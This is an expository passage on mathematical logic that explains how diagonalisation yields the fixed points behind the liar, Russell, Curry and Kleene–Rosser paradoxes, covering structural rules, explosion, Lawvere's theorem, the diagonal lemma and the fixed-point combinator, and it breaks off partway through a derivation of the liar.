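# Diagonal Fixed Points in the Liar, Russell, Curry and Kleene–Rosser Paradoxes, and the Restricted Rules of Inference That Block Them

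## Theories, rules of inference and why one contradiction can prove everything

The liar paradox, Russell's paradox, the Kleene–Rosser paradox and Curry's paradox are short arguments that lead from plausible principles about truth, sets or functions to any conclusion. Each starts from a fixed point, which here is a sentence, set or term equivalent to a statement about itself. Logicians usually obtain one by diagonalisation, applying an expression to itself. The liar goes back to Greek antiquity. Bertrand Russell found the paradox about sets in 1901, and Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser published theirs, about an early logic of functions, in 1935. Haskell Curry gave a version in 1942 that doesn't use the word "not".

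The liar paradox comes from the sentence "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, then, given its meaning, it is not true. If it is not true, then what it means is the case, so it is true.

In standard logic, two ordinary steps lead from a single contradiction to any conclusion, such as that Paris is in Peru. We therefore can't dismiss the paradoxical sentence as a curiosity, and must give up either a principle about truth or one of the rules of inference.

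### Theories and proofs

In logic, a theory is a set of sentences in a fixed language, together with everything that follows from them by the theory's rules. Elementary arithmetic is an example, and "2 + 2 = 4" belongs to it. A proof from assumptions is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an assumption, an axiom of the theory, or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. The notation Γ ⊢ A, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) also uses, means that A follows from the assumptions in Γ (the Greek capital gamma). When nothing is on the left, as in ⊢ A, the proof uses no assumptions and A is a theorem, which means it belongs to the theory.

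Inside the language, ¬A means "not A", A ∨ B means "A or B" (or both), and A → B means "if A then B". The arrow is easy to confuse with the sign ⊢. The arrow builds a new sentence from two others, whereas ⊢ is logicians' shorthand for stating what follows from what. Much of the trouble with Curry's paradox comes from moving between the two in an argument.

### Rules for "if" and "not"

Conditional proof is the rule that if Γ, A ⊢ B, then Γ ⊢ A → B. For example, suppose that the 8:10 train does not run. The next one arrives at 9:40 and the meeting starts at 9:30, so Anna is late. Conditional proof lets us drop the supposition and conclude "If the 8:10 does not run, Anna is late", which we can assert even when the train is running.

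Modus ponens lets us infer B from A → B and A. For example, from "if the 8:10 is not running, Anna is late" and "the 8:10 is not running", it follows that Anna is late. Together, modus ponens and conditional proof ensure that B follows from assumptions Γ and A exactly when A → B follows from Γ alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substructural Logics* compares this with subtraction, where a + b = c exactly when a = c − b. A moves out of the assumptions and into the conditional, much as b moves to the other side of the equation.

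The form of reductio that matters most for the paradoxes is a rule for "not": if A ⊢ ¬A, then ⊢ ¬A. For example, suppose the claim "every rule has an exception" is itself a rule. If the claim is true, it has an exception, which must be a rule without exceptions. So not every rule has an exception. The argument stops there because this negation doesn't imply the original claim, whereas the negation of the liar sentence does imply the liar sentence.

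Textbooks usually also give a broader form of reductio, in which A is refuted if Γ and A together yield some sentence and its negation. The difference between the broad and narrow forms matters for explosion.

### Structural rules

Each rule so far governs a particular word. Structural rules apply to sentences of any form and determine how assumptions combine and how proofs are joined.

| Rule | Form | Everyday example |
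|---|---|---|
| Identity | A ⊢ A | Given that the shop is shut, the shop is shut. |
| Weakening | If Γ ⊢ B, then Γ, A ⊢ B | The timetable proves that Anna will be late, and it still does after someone adds that the café sells tea. |
| Contraction | If Γ, A, A ⊢ B, then Γ, A ⊢ B | An accountant who uses an exchange rate twice in one calculation needs to look it up only once. |
| Cut | If Γ ⊢ A and Δ, A ⊢ B, then Γ, Δ ⊢ B | A receipt proves that Tom was in Leeds at noon, and being in Leeds at noon clears him of a noon burglary in York, so the receipt clears him. |

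Logicians have disputed all of these rules, even though they look obvious. Many people dislike one consequence of weakening, for instance. Identity gives p ⊢ p, weakening gives p, q ⊢ p, and conditional proof turns this into p ⊢ q → p. So from "Anna is late" it follows that if the café sells tea, Anna is late. Relevant logicians, who require the premises of a valid argument to bear on its conclusion, reject weakening for this sort of reason.

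Contraction is hard to notice because nobody counts how often an ordinary proof uses a line. For example, from p → (p → q) and the assumption p, modus ponens yields p → q. A second use of p, again by modus ponens, yields q. Strictly, then, the proof establishes p → (p → q), p, p ⊢ q, with p listed twice. Contraction merges the two copies of p, and conditional proof then gives p → q. The narrow form of reductio also tacitly relies on contraction, since it uses A once to derive ¬A and again to contradict ¬A.

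The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on substructural logics illustrates cut with buying: if A buys B, and B buys C, then whoever holds A can get C. If we extend the comparison, contraction fails, because one ten-euro note does not buy what two buy. One can therefore coherently keep cut and reject contraction if one treats assumptions as resources that are used up, rather than as facts that remain available.

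There is also a more general argument for cut. Suppose an inference is valid when its conclusion holds in every situation where its premises hold. If A holds in every situation where Γ holds, and B holds in every situation where Δ and A both hold, then B holds in every situation where Γ and Δ both hold. This reasoning doesn't depend on the structure or content of the sentences, so it applies to peculiar sentences too. Anyone who rejects cut therefore needs a different account of validity.

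### From one contradiction to every statement

Explosion is the rule A, ¬A ⊢ B, for any B. Its usual derivation uses two rules for "or", which the University of Hong Kong's course notes *Elementary Logic II* list as the basic pair for that word. "Or"-introduction goes from A to A ∨ B: the keys are in the kitchen, so they are in the kitchen or in the car. Disjunctive syllogism goes from A ∨ B and ¬A to B: the keys are in the kitchen or in the car, and they are not in the kitchen, so they are in the car.

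1. A (assumption)
2. ¬A (assumption)
3. A ∨ B (from 1, by "or"-introduction: **a critic can refuse this step**)
4. B (from 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism: **a critic can refuse this step**)

The derivation works for any B. For example, if the keys both are and are not in the kitchen, then it is true that they are in the kitchen or Paris is in Peru. Since they are also not in the kitchen, it follows that Paris is in Peru. The argument is usually named after the American logician C. I. Lewis, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered it in the twelfth century.

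The objection to line 4 is that disjunctive syllogism relies on ¬A to rule out A, leaving B, but A still holds at line 1. Since A was also the only reason for accepting A ∨ B, nothing has been ruled out. The Cologne School of the late fifteenth century rejected disjunctive syllogism to avoid explosion, and many relevant logicians have done the same. Milne (2020), in *Disjunction and Disjunctive Syllogism*, observes that the rule's bad reputation comes from derivations that also use other rules for "or". Those derivations leave open which rule is at fault.

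In *Common sense for concurrency and strong paraconsistency using unstratified inference and reflection*, the computer scientist Carl Hewitt (2008) instead drops "or"-introduction, which blocks line 3. Hewitt's system, Direct Logic, is meant for reasoning about large software systems whose code and documentation contradict each other, and Hewitt considered disjunctive syllogism too natural in that work to give up. Direct Logic therefore loses a small part of Boolean algebra. One can still infer A from "A and (A or B)", but can no longer infer "A and (A or B)" from A.

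A less conspicuous step is also open to objection. Line 4 relies on line 3 as already established, which is an application of cut. *Disjunctive Syllogism without Ex falso* presents a medieval forerunner of Lewis's argument in which every line is a conditional, and it twice cites transitivity, the rule for chaining conditionals, by name. So a critic could accept both A ⊢ A ∨ B and A ∨ B, ¬A ⊢ B but refuse to combine them.

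Changing the rules for "or" is not enough, because Hewitt also gives a derivation that doesn't use it. The derivation starts from A and ¬A and adds the assumption ¬B. These assumptions are contradictory, so the broad form of reductio rejects ¬B, even though ¬B played no part in producing the contradiction. This yields ¬¬B, and cancelling the double negation gives B. Direct Logic therefore keeps only the narrow form, which lets one reject a proposition only if it entails its own negation.

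### Inconsistent theories and trivial theories

*Non-trivial inconsistent theories* defines a theory as inconsistent if it contains both A and ¬A for some sentence A, and as trivial if it contains every sentence of its language. Other sources, including the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, call a non-trivial theory "coherent" or "absolutely consistent". A trivial theory whose language has negation is inconsistent. The converse holds only if the theory's logic has explosion, and logicians call a logic without explosion paraconsistent.

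Triviality is much worse than inconsistency. A trivial theory of arithmetic contains every arithmetical sentence, including both "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", so it cannot settle any question. An inconsistent theory can still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paraconsistent logic gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which an electron circles the nucleus without radiating energy, although Maxwell's equations, which were part of the same theory, require an orbiting electron to radiate. Physicists did not infer every sentence about electrons from this contradiction, but it is unclear what that shows about their logic, since they may have kept the conflicting parts of the theory apart. Bryson Brown and Graham Priest reconstruct the case in roughly this way, dividing the theory into consistent fragments and limiting the flow of information between them.

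Curry's paradox can prove any sentence directly, without first deriving a contradiction, so triviality describes the effect of all four paradoxes better than inconsistency does.

### Naive truth and naive comprehension

Here ⟨A⟩ is a name of the sentence A, and T⟨A⟩ is the sentence that A is true. Naive truth is the principle that A ⊢ T⟨A⟩ and T⟨A⟩ ⊢ A for every sentence A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) calls the first rule "capture" and the second "release". Alfred Tarski's better-known formula, T⟨A⟩ ↔ A ("A is true if and only if A"), is equivalent to this pair of rules where conditional proof and modus ponens hold, but not always in weaker logics.

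It is hard to imagine someone who grants that snow is white but doubts that "snow is white" is true. Few notions satisfy both capture and release as truth does. Knowledge satisfies release, since whatever is known is so, but not capture, since many facts are unknown. Possibility satisfies only capture, since whatever is so is possible but not everything possible is so. Having both rules also makes the word "true" useful. Someone who accepts a theory cannot recite its infinitely many consequences, but can say "Everything that follows from this theory is true" and then use release to derive any consequence they need. Deflationists, who hold that there is little more to truth than this, often regard capture and release as defining the word, and therefore as not open to revision.

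Naive comprehension is the principle that for every condition φ(x) the language can express, there is a set {x : φ(x)} of exactly the things that meet it. For example, the condition "x is a prime number below ten" determines the set of 2, 3, 5 and 7. Just as naive truth lets a sentence and the claim that it is true follow from each other, naive comprehension lets "φ(t)" and "t is a member of {x : φ(x)}" follow from each other, for any t. Much of the principle's appeal is that people usually explain a set as whatever satisfies a stated condition, and no one expects to have to check first whether the condition is permitted.

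Both principles turn something one can state into an object one can name. Diagonalisation uses the fact that this name can then appear inside the sentence or condition it came from.

### Derivable and admissible rules

Some disputes about the paradoxes depend on what it means for a system to "have" a rule. A rule is derivable if the system's own steps lead from its premises to its conclusion. It is admissible if adding it would produce no new theorems. Every derivable rule is admissible, but an admissible rule need not be derivable.

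A toy system about whole numbers from 0 upwards has one axiom, "0 is listed", and one rule, which infers "n + 2 is listed" from "n is listed". Its theorems list the even numbers. The rule from "n is listed" to "n + 4 is listed" is derivable, because applying the original rule twice gives the same result. The rule from "n + 2 is listed" back to "n is listed" is not derivable, because no steps in the system lead downwards. It is still admissible, because the only way to prove "n + 2 is listed" is to prove "n is listed" first.

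An admissible rule can stop being admissible when we add an axiom, whereas a derivable rule still holds. If we add the axiom "3 is listed", the derivable rule still takes us from 3 to 7. The downward rule is no longer admissible, because it now yields "1 is listed", which the enlarged system cannot otherwise prove. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that cut is admissible in his calculus for pure logic, meaning that anything provable with cut is also provable without it. His theorem does not guarantee that cut remains admissible once we add rules for truth or sets.

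Hewitt uses "admissible" in an unrelated sense. In Direct Logic, a proposition is admissible for a theory when its negation entails, in that theory, that the negation is provable.

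## How diagonalisation produces a fixed point

Nearly all the fixed points behind the paradoxes come from one short calculation with a table. In any application, most of the work is showing that the table contains the row the calculation requires.

### The table and its missing row

Let A be a set of labels for both the rows and the columns of a table, and let E(a, x) be the entry in row a and column x. The entries come from some set B. Row a is then the function from A to B that takes x to E(a, x).

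Now take any function g from B to B, and define h(x) = g(E(x, x)). To find h(x), look up the diagonal entry for x and apply g to it. Suppose that h is itself one of the rows, say row a. Then E(a, x) = h(x) for every x. This includes the case where x is a, so

E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)).

The entry E(a, a) is therefore a fixed point of g. If every function from A to B appears as a row, then every g has a fixed point. For a particular g, however, it is enough that its own h appears as a row, as Higuchi (2026) points out in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*.

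When g has no fixed point, the same calculation shows that h is not in the table. For example, the labels could be 0, 1 and 2, the entries could be zeros and ones, and g could be negation, which swaps 0 and 1.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| h | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 0, so h is 1, 0, 1. It differs from row 0 at x = 0, from row 1 at x = 1 and from row 2 at x = 2. If we add h as row 3, the table also needs a column 3, and the larger table still doesn't contain its own swapped diagonal, which differs from row 3 at x = 3 whatever entry we put there.

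Counting would do just as well for a table this small, because there are eight functions from three labels to {0, 1} and only three rows. Counting is less help with infinite tables, but the diagonal works as before. Georg Cantor used it in an 1891 proof, and Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* reprints that proof in translation. Cantor took the real numbers from 0 to 1 and the functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of them. If there were only as many functions as numbers, some φ(x, z) would give every function as z ranged over the numbers. But no z gives the function that differs from φ(x, x) at every x. The general result, Cantor's theorem, is that pairing each member of a set with one of its subsets always leaves out some subset.

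Yanofsky shows that the argument works without the diagonal, as long as we change at least one entry in every row and use each column once. In the table above, we could swap row 0 at x = 2, row 1 at x = 0 and row 2 at x = 1. All three entries are 1, so the new function has the values 0, 0, 0 and is also missing from the table. Yanofsky leaves open whether self-reference plays any real part in these results. Self-reference does play a part in the paradoxes about truth and sets, where the diagonal entry is a formula applied to its own code or a set tested for membership in itself.

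### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969 F. William Lawvere's *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* used categories to give the table argument a general form. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Two arrows compose when one ends where the other begins, and each object has an identity arrow that leaves any arrow composed with it unchanged. Sets and functions form a category, as do many other kinds of structure with the functions that preserve them.

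A category is cartesian closed if it has three further things:

- an object 1 with exactly one arrow to it from every object (among sets, any one-element set);
- a product A × B of any two objects, which corresponds to the set of pairs;
- an exponential Yᴬ for any two objects, which corresponds to the set of functions from A to Y.

A point of A is an arrow from 1 to A. Among sets, points are just elements.

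Lawvere's theorem is that if a cartesian closed category contains an object A and a weakly point-surjective arrow from A to Yᴬ, then Y has the fixed-point property, meaning that every arrow t from Y to Y has a point y with t(y) = y. An arrow from A to Yᴬ amounts to a table, since it assigns a row to each point of A. It is weakly point-surjective if, for every arrow f from A to Y, some row agrees with f at every point of A.

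The contrapositive is that if some arrow from Y to Y has no fixed point, then no object A has a weakly point-surjective arrow to Yᴬ. Lawvere identified this with the "diagonal argument", and Cantor's theorem is the case where Y is {0, 1} and the arrow is negation.

The proof is the calculation above, which doesn't use exponentials once the table is in place. Lawvere therefore also stated a version for any category with finite products. It shows that two conditions cannot both hold: that some table has a row for every arrow from A to Y, and that some arrow from Y to Y has no fixed point. The theorem doesn't determine which condition to give up.

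The rows must match exactly. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* gives an example with infinite sequences of points on a circle. A countable list can contain sequences as close as we like to every such sequence. But a nontrivial rotation of the circle has no fixed point, so a list of approximations doesn't satisfy the theorem's hypothesis.

Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) note in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* that, among sets, the theorem is useful only in its contrapositive form. Any set with two or more elements has a function to itself without a fixed point, so a complete table exists only when just one entry is possible. Interesting fixed points require a category with fewer arrows.

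Higuchi works out such a case, in which sets of natural numbers serve both as data and as programs. Each number codes an instruction of the form "output n once the input contains the finite set u". The number 14 codes the instruction to output 4 whatever the input, and 98 codes the instruction to output 7 once the input contains 1 and 2. The program {14, 98} therefore turns {1} into {4}, and {1, 2} into {4, 7}. The arrows are the operations that such programs can carry out, so the table is complete and every arrow has a fixed point. For example, the operation that adds 1 to each member of a set and then puts in 0 has the set of all natural numbers as its fixed point. The operation that exchanges members and non-members has no fixed point, but no program can carry it out, because adding numbers to a program's input never removes any from its output.

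### The diagonal lemma of arithmetic

Formulas of arithmetic are about numbers, so a formula can refer to a formula only through a numerical code. Santos (2019), in *Diagonalization in Formal Mathematics*, assigns an odd number to each symbol, such as 1 to "=" and 13 to "0". The code of a string is the product of successive primes (2, 3, 5 and so on), each raised to one more than the number of the symbol in that position. The code of "0 = 0" is 2¹⁴ × 3² × 5¹⁴ = 900,000,000,000,000. Factorising the code recovers the string.

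The language names the number n by a numeral, which is "0" with n copies of the successor sign S in front of it. Below, ⟨A⟩ is the numeral for the code of A. Under the usual codings, a sentence cannot contain the numeral for its own code, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes. In Santos's coding, this is because the code of a sentence is far larger than the number of symbols in it, so the numeral is too long to fit in the sentence.

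A sentence can still contain a recipe that produces its own code. English has a parallel:

Diagonalisation produces a fixed point by applying a phrase to its own quotation, as in this sentence: "yields a sentence of more than a hundred letters when appended to its own quotation" yields a sentence of more than a hundred letters when appended to its own quotation. Appending the quoted phrase to its quotation produces that same sentence, so the sentence is true exactly when it has more than a hundred letters, and it has 138. Replacing the property of having more than a hundred letters with another property P gives a sentence that is true exactly when it has P, which is a fixed point for P.

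The example sentence is about itself, and it is true because it has 138 letters. It refers to itself by quoting half of itself and describing how to build the rest, without using the word "this" or quoting the whole sentence. The pattern comes from W. V. Quine, whose own example used "falsehood" and so produced a liar sentence.

In arithmetic, coding replaces quotation and substitution replaces appending. Let T be a theory that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and whose axioms a computer could list. The diagonal lemma is that for every formula α(y) with one free variable (one blank to fill), there is a sentence G such that

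T ⊢ G ↔ α(⟨G⟩).

The proof below follows Higuchi's. The sign ∧ means "and", ∀y means "for every y", and ∃y means "there is a y such that".

1. Let d be the function that applies a formula to its own code. If n is the code of a formula with one free variable, d(n) is the code of the sentence we get by putting the numeral for n in place of that variable.
2. A simple mechanical procedure computes d, so arithmetic has a formula D(x, y) that represents it. In other words, for each particular number n, T ⊢ ∀y (D(n, y) ↔ y = d(n)), with numerals for n and d(n).
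3. Let β(v) be the formula ∃y (D(v, y) ∧ α(y)). It means that applying formula number v to its own code gives a sentence whose code satisfies α.
4. Let e be the code of β, and let G be β(e), which is β applied to its own code.
5. By the definition of d, the number d(e) is the code of β(e), and β(e) is G.
6. From lines 2 and 5, T ⊢ ∀y (D(e, y) ↔ y = ⟨G⟩).
7. G is the sentence ∃y (D(e, y) ∧ α(y)), so line 6 gives T ⊢ G ↔ ∃y (y = ⟨G⟩ ∧ α(y)).
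8. Only one number equals ⟨G⟩, so T ⊢ G ↔ α(⟨G⟩).

In terms of the table, the entry for formulas a and x is the sentence a(⟨x⟩), and β is the row for h.

Many logicians find this proof easy to check but hard to understand. Serény, in *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, quotes one who had hoped for "an insightful proof" of so deep a theorem and found none. As Serény's title suggests, the proof can be understood through Kurt Grelling's paradox, which concerns the adjective "heterological". This adjective applies to adjectives that do not describe themselves, such as "monosyllabic". If α means "is not true", then β means "is not true of its own code", which is the arithmetical counterpart of "heterological", and G is the counterpart of "'Heterological' is heterological".

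The lemma needs much less than Peano arithmetic. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) proves it for Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms and no induction. We therefore can't avoid these fixed points by adopting a slightly weaker arithmetic.

### Who proved the lemma

Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness paper opens with a sketch of one case of the construction, which Smith sets out in *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*. Gödel lists the formulas with one free variable as φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and considers the property a number n has when φₙ(n) is not provable. Some formula on the list, φ_q, expresses this property, so φ_q(q) is true exactly when it is not provable.

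Rudolf Carnap recognised in *Logische Syntax der Sprache* (1934) that the construction does not depend on provability and that, for any formula α, there is a sentence G that is true exactly when α(⟨G⟩) is true. Gödel credited Carnap with this generalisation in lectures the same year, and many authors now credit Carnap with the diagonal lemma.

Smith disputes the attribution because Carnap showed that two sentences have the same truth value, whereas the modern lemma says that a theory proves them equivalent. Deutsch (2012), in *The Diagonalization Lemma (historical qn)*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, concluded after some wavering that Carnap did prove the modern lemma, and may only have left out an application of the completeness theorem, by which a theory proves whatever holds in all its models. But that theorem applies only if the equivalence holds in every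 model of the theory, and Carnap's argument, as Smith reconstructs it, is about truth in the intended interpretation.

*Fifty Years of Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (Smorynski 1981) leaves Carnap out. It credits Gödel with a single instance in 1931, Barkley Rosser with stating the lemma for sentences in 1939, and Richard Montague with publishing the most general form in 1962. Smith gives Gödel less credit. On Smith's reading, Gödel had still not stated the provable equivalence in 1934.

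*A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser* (2022) names the lemma after both Gödel and Carnap, but separates a version about truth from a version about proof. It also gives an intermediate result, in which Robinson arithmetic proves that at least one sentence on a finite list is a fixed point. The derivations of the paradoxes take place inside a theory, so they need the version about proof, and 1939 is the safer date for that version.

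### The fixed-point combinator

The lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church devised around 1930, is a notation for functions in which a function can be applied to itself without coding. The term λx.M stands for the function that takes x to M, and writing two terms side by side applies the first to the second. The main rule of computation is that λx.M applied to N becomes M with x replaced by N throughout. If we add ordinary arithmetic to the notation, for example, (λx.x + 1)3 becomes 3 + 1. Two terms are convertible if steps of this kind, taken forwards or backwards, lead from one to the other.

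In the original, untyped calculus, any term can apply to any term, including itself. Given a term F, let

W = λx.F(xx).

Applying W to itself means replacing x with W in F(xx):

WW = (λx.F(xx))W = F(WW).

In the table, the entry E(a, x) is the term ax. The function h takes x to F(xx), and W is the row for h, so Wx = F(xx) for every x. When x is W, this becomes WW = F(WW), so WW is a fixed point of F.

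The construction is the same for every F, so we can write it as a single term, Y = λf.(λx.f(xx))(λx.f(xx)). This term is a fixed-point combinator, meaning that YF converts to F(YF) for any F. nLab cites the existence of such terms as a positive application of Lawvere's theorem. The diagonal lemma needed a coding and a proof that arithmetic represents substitution, but in the lambda calculus the rules for forming terms already supply the missing row.

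Many of these fixed points have no value in the usual sense, because computing them never finishes. If F is the identity function, W is λx.xx, and WW converts to itself in one step. If F adds 1, no number can be a fixed point, but WW still converts to WW + 1.

### Three grades of fixed point

Whether an operation has a fixed point depends on what counts as equality. No number n equals n + 1, but Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem implies that any standard numbering of computer programs contains consecutive programs, e and e + 1, that compute the same function. The fixed points in the paradoxes come in three grades.

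| Grade | Example | What lets us replace one side with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of expressions | A sentence α(k) whose own code is k | Nothing, because there is only one expression |
| Convertibility | WW and F(WW) | The computation rules |
| Provable equivalence | G and α(⟨G⟩) | The logic of ↔, including modus ponens |

Whether a sentence can contain the numeral for its own code depends on the coding, despite the point above about length. *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018) constructs a computable coding in which, for every formula ψ, there is a number k such that the sentence ψ(k) has the code k. With such a coding, the paper proves the diagonal lemma without the usual work on substitution, even for the theory R, which is weaker than Robinson arithmetic.

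*Self-reference Upfront* (2020) considers a condition on codings, strong monotonicity, that excludes those contrived to produce self-reference. Even under this condition, a sentence can contain a compound term whose value is the sentence's own code, much as "7 × 6" has the value 42 without being the numeral for it. The strong diagonal lemma guarantees such terms, and Santos argues that one cannot derive it from the ordinary diagonal lemma.

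The grades matter once a logician restricts the rules of inference. Using a provable equivalence to replace G with α(⟨G⟩) requires modus ponens, so a logician who weakens the rules for "if" has to check what the equivalence still allows. No such check is needed when the two expressions are identical. Replacing convertible terms is nearly as hard to block, provided that the system lets us exchange them inside statements. Making ↔ too weak to use is therefore not enough to block the paradoxes, since one can name a sentence directly so that G and α(⟨G⟩) are identical.

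### Why a fixed point is not yet a paradox

The diagonal lemma applies to every formula of arithmetic with one free variable, and most of its fixed points are uninteresting. Under Santos's coding, every sentence has an even code because 2 is always a factor. The fixed point of "y is even" is therefore a theorem, and so is the negation of the fixed point of "y is odd". Nobody has found a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, although it has a fixed point for every formula, including those that contain "not".

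Gödel's fixed point comes close to a contradiction without producing one. Let Prov(y) be the formula that expresses "y is the code of a provable sentence", and let G be a sentence with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⟨G⟩). Suppose that T proves G. The proof can be verified in T, so T ⊢ Prov(⟨G⟩). But by the equivalence, T also proves ¬Prov(⟨G⟩), so T is inconsistent. Hence, if T is consistent, it does not prove G. Suppose instead that T is consistent and proves ¬G. Then T ⊢ Prov(⟨G⟩), although no proof of G exists. T therefore proves a false statement that a certain number exists, so it is unsound. If T proves no such falsehoods, it proves neither G nor ¬G.

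The result is incompleteness rather than contradiction because Prov obeys weaker rules than naive truth does. If T proves A, it also proves Prov(⟨A⟩). But we cannot in general infer Prov(⟨A⟩) when A is only assumed, or infer A from Prov(⟨A⟩). If Prov allowed both inferences, G would be the liar sentence and T would be inconsistent. Alfred Tarski's theorem is the corresponding limit on arithmetic: no consistent theory of this kind contains a formula Tr(y) such that Tr(⟨A⟩) ↔ A is a theorem for every sentence A.

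The lambda calculus is similar. We can add a constant N, intended to mean "not", and let F be N. Then WW converts to N(WW), but no contradiction follows, because the calculus has no rules about N. A contradiction can arise if we add such rules and apply them to every term as if it were a statement.

### What the table leaves to each application

Lawvere's theorem isolates what the arguments share, but each application needs its own table and its own reason for thinking that h is a row.

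| Application | Entry E(a, x) | Operation g | Source of the row for h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor's theorem | 1 if x is in the subset paired with a, otherwise 0 | Swap 0 and 1 | The assumption that every subset has a partner |
| Russell's paradox | 1 if x is a member of the set a, otherwise 0 | Swap 0 and 1 | Naive comprehension |
| Halting problem | 1 if program a halts on input x, otherwise 0 | Swap 0 and 1 | The assumption that some program computes the table |
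| Diagonal lemma | The sentence a(⟨x⟩) | A ↦ α(⟨A⟩) | Coding, and the formula that represents substitution |
| Fixed-point combinator | The term ax | F | The rules for forming terms |

The bottom two rows of the table describe actual constructions. In the other three, the supposed source of h leads to a contradiction, so that source doesn't exist.

Coding takes far more effort than the diagonal step. Smith counts 45 stages in Gödel's 1931 demonstration that checking a proof is a mechanical operation on codes. Gödel only sketched the further result that the formal system can represent all such operations. Lawvere avoided this work by assuming its results. His 1969 version of Tarski's theorem assumes that substitution is definable in the theory, and his version of Gödel's theorem also assumes that a formula represents provability. The second assumption requires that the theory prove Prov(⟨A⟩)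 only when it proves A, which does not follow from consistency alone.

The argument can also fail if the table is badly chosen. Yanofsky's proof of the diagonal lemma treats provably equivalent formulas as one object, and then applies formulas to the codes of these objects. But distinct formulas have different codes even when they are equivalent. Higuchi points out that if n is the code of one of two equivalent formulas, the formula "z = n" is true of that code and false of the other's. The table entry therefore depends on which formula we pick to stand for the object, so Yanofsky's function isn't well defined. The lemma still holds, because the proof above works with codes throughout and uses provable equivalence only in its conclusion.

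### Are there only limitations?

Yanofsky takes the scheme to show that "there are really no paradoxes", only limitations. On this view, a paradox arises when we ignore a limit on what a system can represent. The barber who shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves doesn't trouble us, because we conclude that no such barber exists. Yanofsky thinks we should treat Russell's paradox the same way and conclude that the sets that are not members of themselves do not form a set.

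This is a reasonable response to Russell's paradox, and it fits Cantor's and Tarski's theorems well, but Lawvere's theorem doesn't establish it. By that theorem, a complete table and an operation with no fixed point can't both exist. Yanofsky always gives up the table, but one could instead hold that the operation has a fixed point. For instance, if there is a third value besides true and false, negation can leave it unchanged. Abramsky and Zvesper describe a more general alternative, in logics where every definable operation is monotone (roughly, making the input more true never makes the output less true). If the values are suitably ordered, such operations have fixed points by a theorem of Knaster and Tarski that doesn't use diagonalisation. Saul Kripke's construction of a truth predicate relies on fixed points of this kind.

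Yanofsky illustrates a limit to adding a third truth value. Suppose the values are true, meaningless and false, and an operation turns true into false and the other two into true. This operation has no fixed point, so anyone who adds the third value must explain why the language cannot express "false or meaningless", which is again a limitation on what the language can represent.

Yanofsky's view is harder to apply to natural language because, as Yanofsky acknowledges, English does contain the words "true" and "describes", so we can't simply conclude that the relevant row is missing. In Richard's paradox, for example, we list the English phrases that describe real numbers between 0 and 1, and define a number whose nth digit is 9 minus the nth digit of the number that the nth phrase describes. No digit equals 9 minus itself, so the new number differs from every number on the list. Yet this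 definition describes it in English, so it should be on the list. Yanofsky concedes that "this paradox remains".

Yanofsky makes the same concession about an argument that Yanofsky calls Löb's paradox, which appears to prove any sentence P from a sentence C equivalent to "if C then P". Yanofsky suspects that we need to restrict the formulas to which the diagonal lemma applies, but the lemma holds for every formula of arithmetic. The fault lies in the formula Yanofsky applies it to, which contains an operation that turns a code back into the sentence it codes, so that one can assert the sentence. Arithmetic has no operation that does this for all its sentences. A formula that did would satisfy Tarski's condition on Tr, so adding one to arithmetic amounts to adding naive truth.

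## The liar and Russell's paradox, line by line

To derive the liar paradox inside a theory, we can add naive truth to arithmetic. Let S be Peano arithmetic with one new predicate, T, which stands for "is true". S has capture and release for every sentence of the enlarged language, including sentences that contain T. The proof of the diagonal lemma works as before, with one more symbol to code. For the formula ¬T(y), the lemma gives a sentence L such that

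⊢ L ↔ ¬T⟨L⟩.

This L is the liar sentence, a fixed point of "not true". By modus ponens, ¬T⟨L⟩ follows from L, and L follows from ¬T⟨L⟩.

### The liar with and without excluded middle

The familiar derivation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in much the same form, uses excluded middle, the principle that A ∨ ¬A holds for every A. It also uses proof by cases, the rule that whatever follows from each of A and B follows from A ∨ B.

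1. T⟨L⟩ ∨ ¬T⟨L⟩ (excluded middle)
2. Case one: T⟨L⟩ (assumption)
3. L (from 2, by release)
4. ¬T⟨L⟩ (from 3, by the fixed point)
5. T⟨L⟩ ∧ ¬T⟨L⟩ (from 2 and 4)
6. Case two: ¬T⟨L⟩ (assumption)
7. L (from 6, by the fixed point)
8. T⟨L⟩ (from 7, by capture)
9. T⟨L⟩ ∧ ¬T⟨L⟩ (from 6 and 8)
10. T⟨L⟩ ∧ ¬T⟨L⟩ (from 1, 5 and 9, by proof by cases)
11. B, for any sentence B (from 10, by explosion)

Calling L neither true nor false doesn't avoid the contradiction, because a sentence that is neither is not true, which puts us back in case two. Many people first react to the liar this way, which makes line 1 an obvious target. The reaction does work for "This sentence is false", which leads to a contradiction only if every sentence is true or false.

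A more thorough response is to drop excluded middle altogether, as intuitionistic logic does. This logic grew out of the work of L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that we may assert that a mathematical object exists only if we have a procedure for constructing it. But the paradox doesn't need line 1. The narrow form of reductio, which intuitionists accept, can do the same work:

1. T⟨L⟩ ⊢ L (release)
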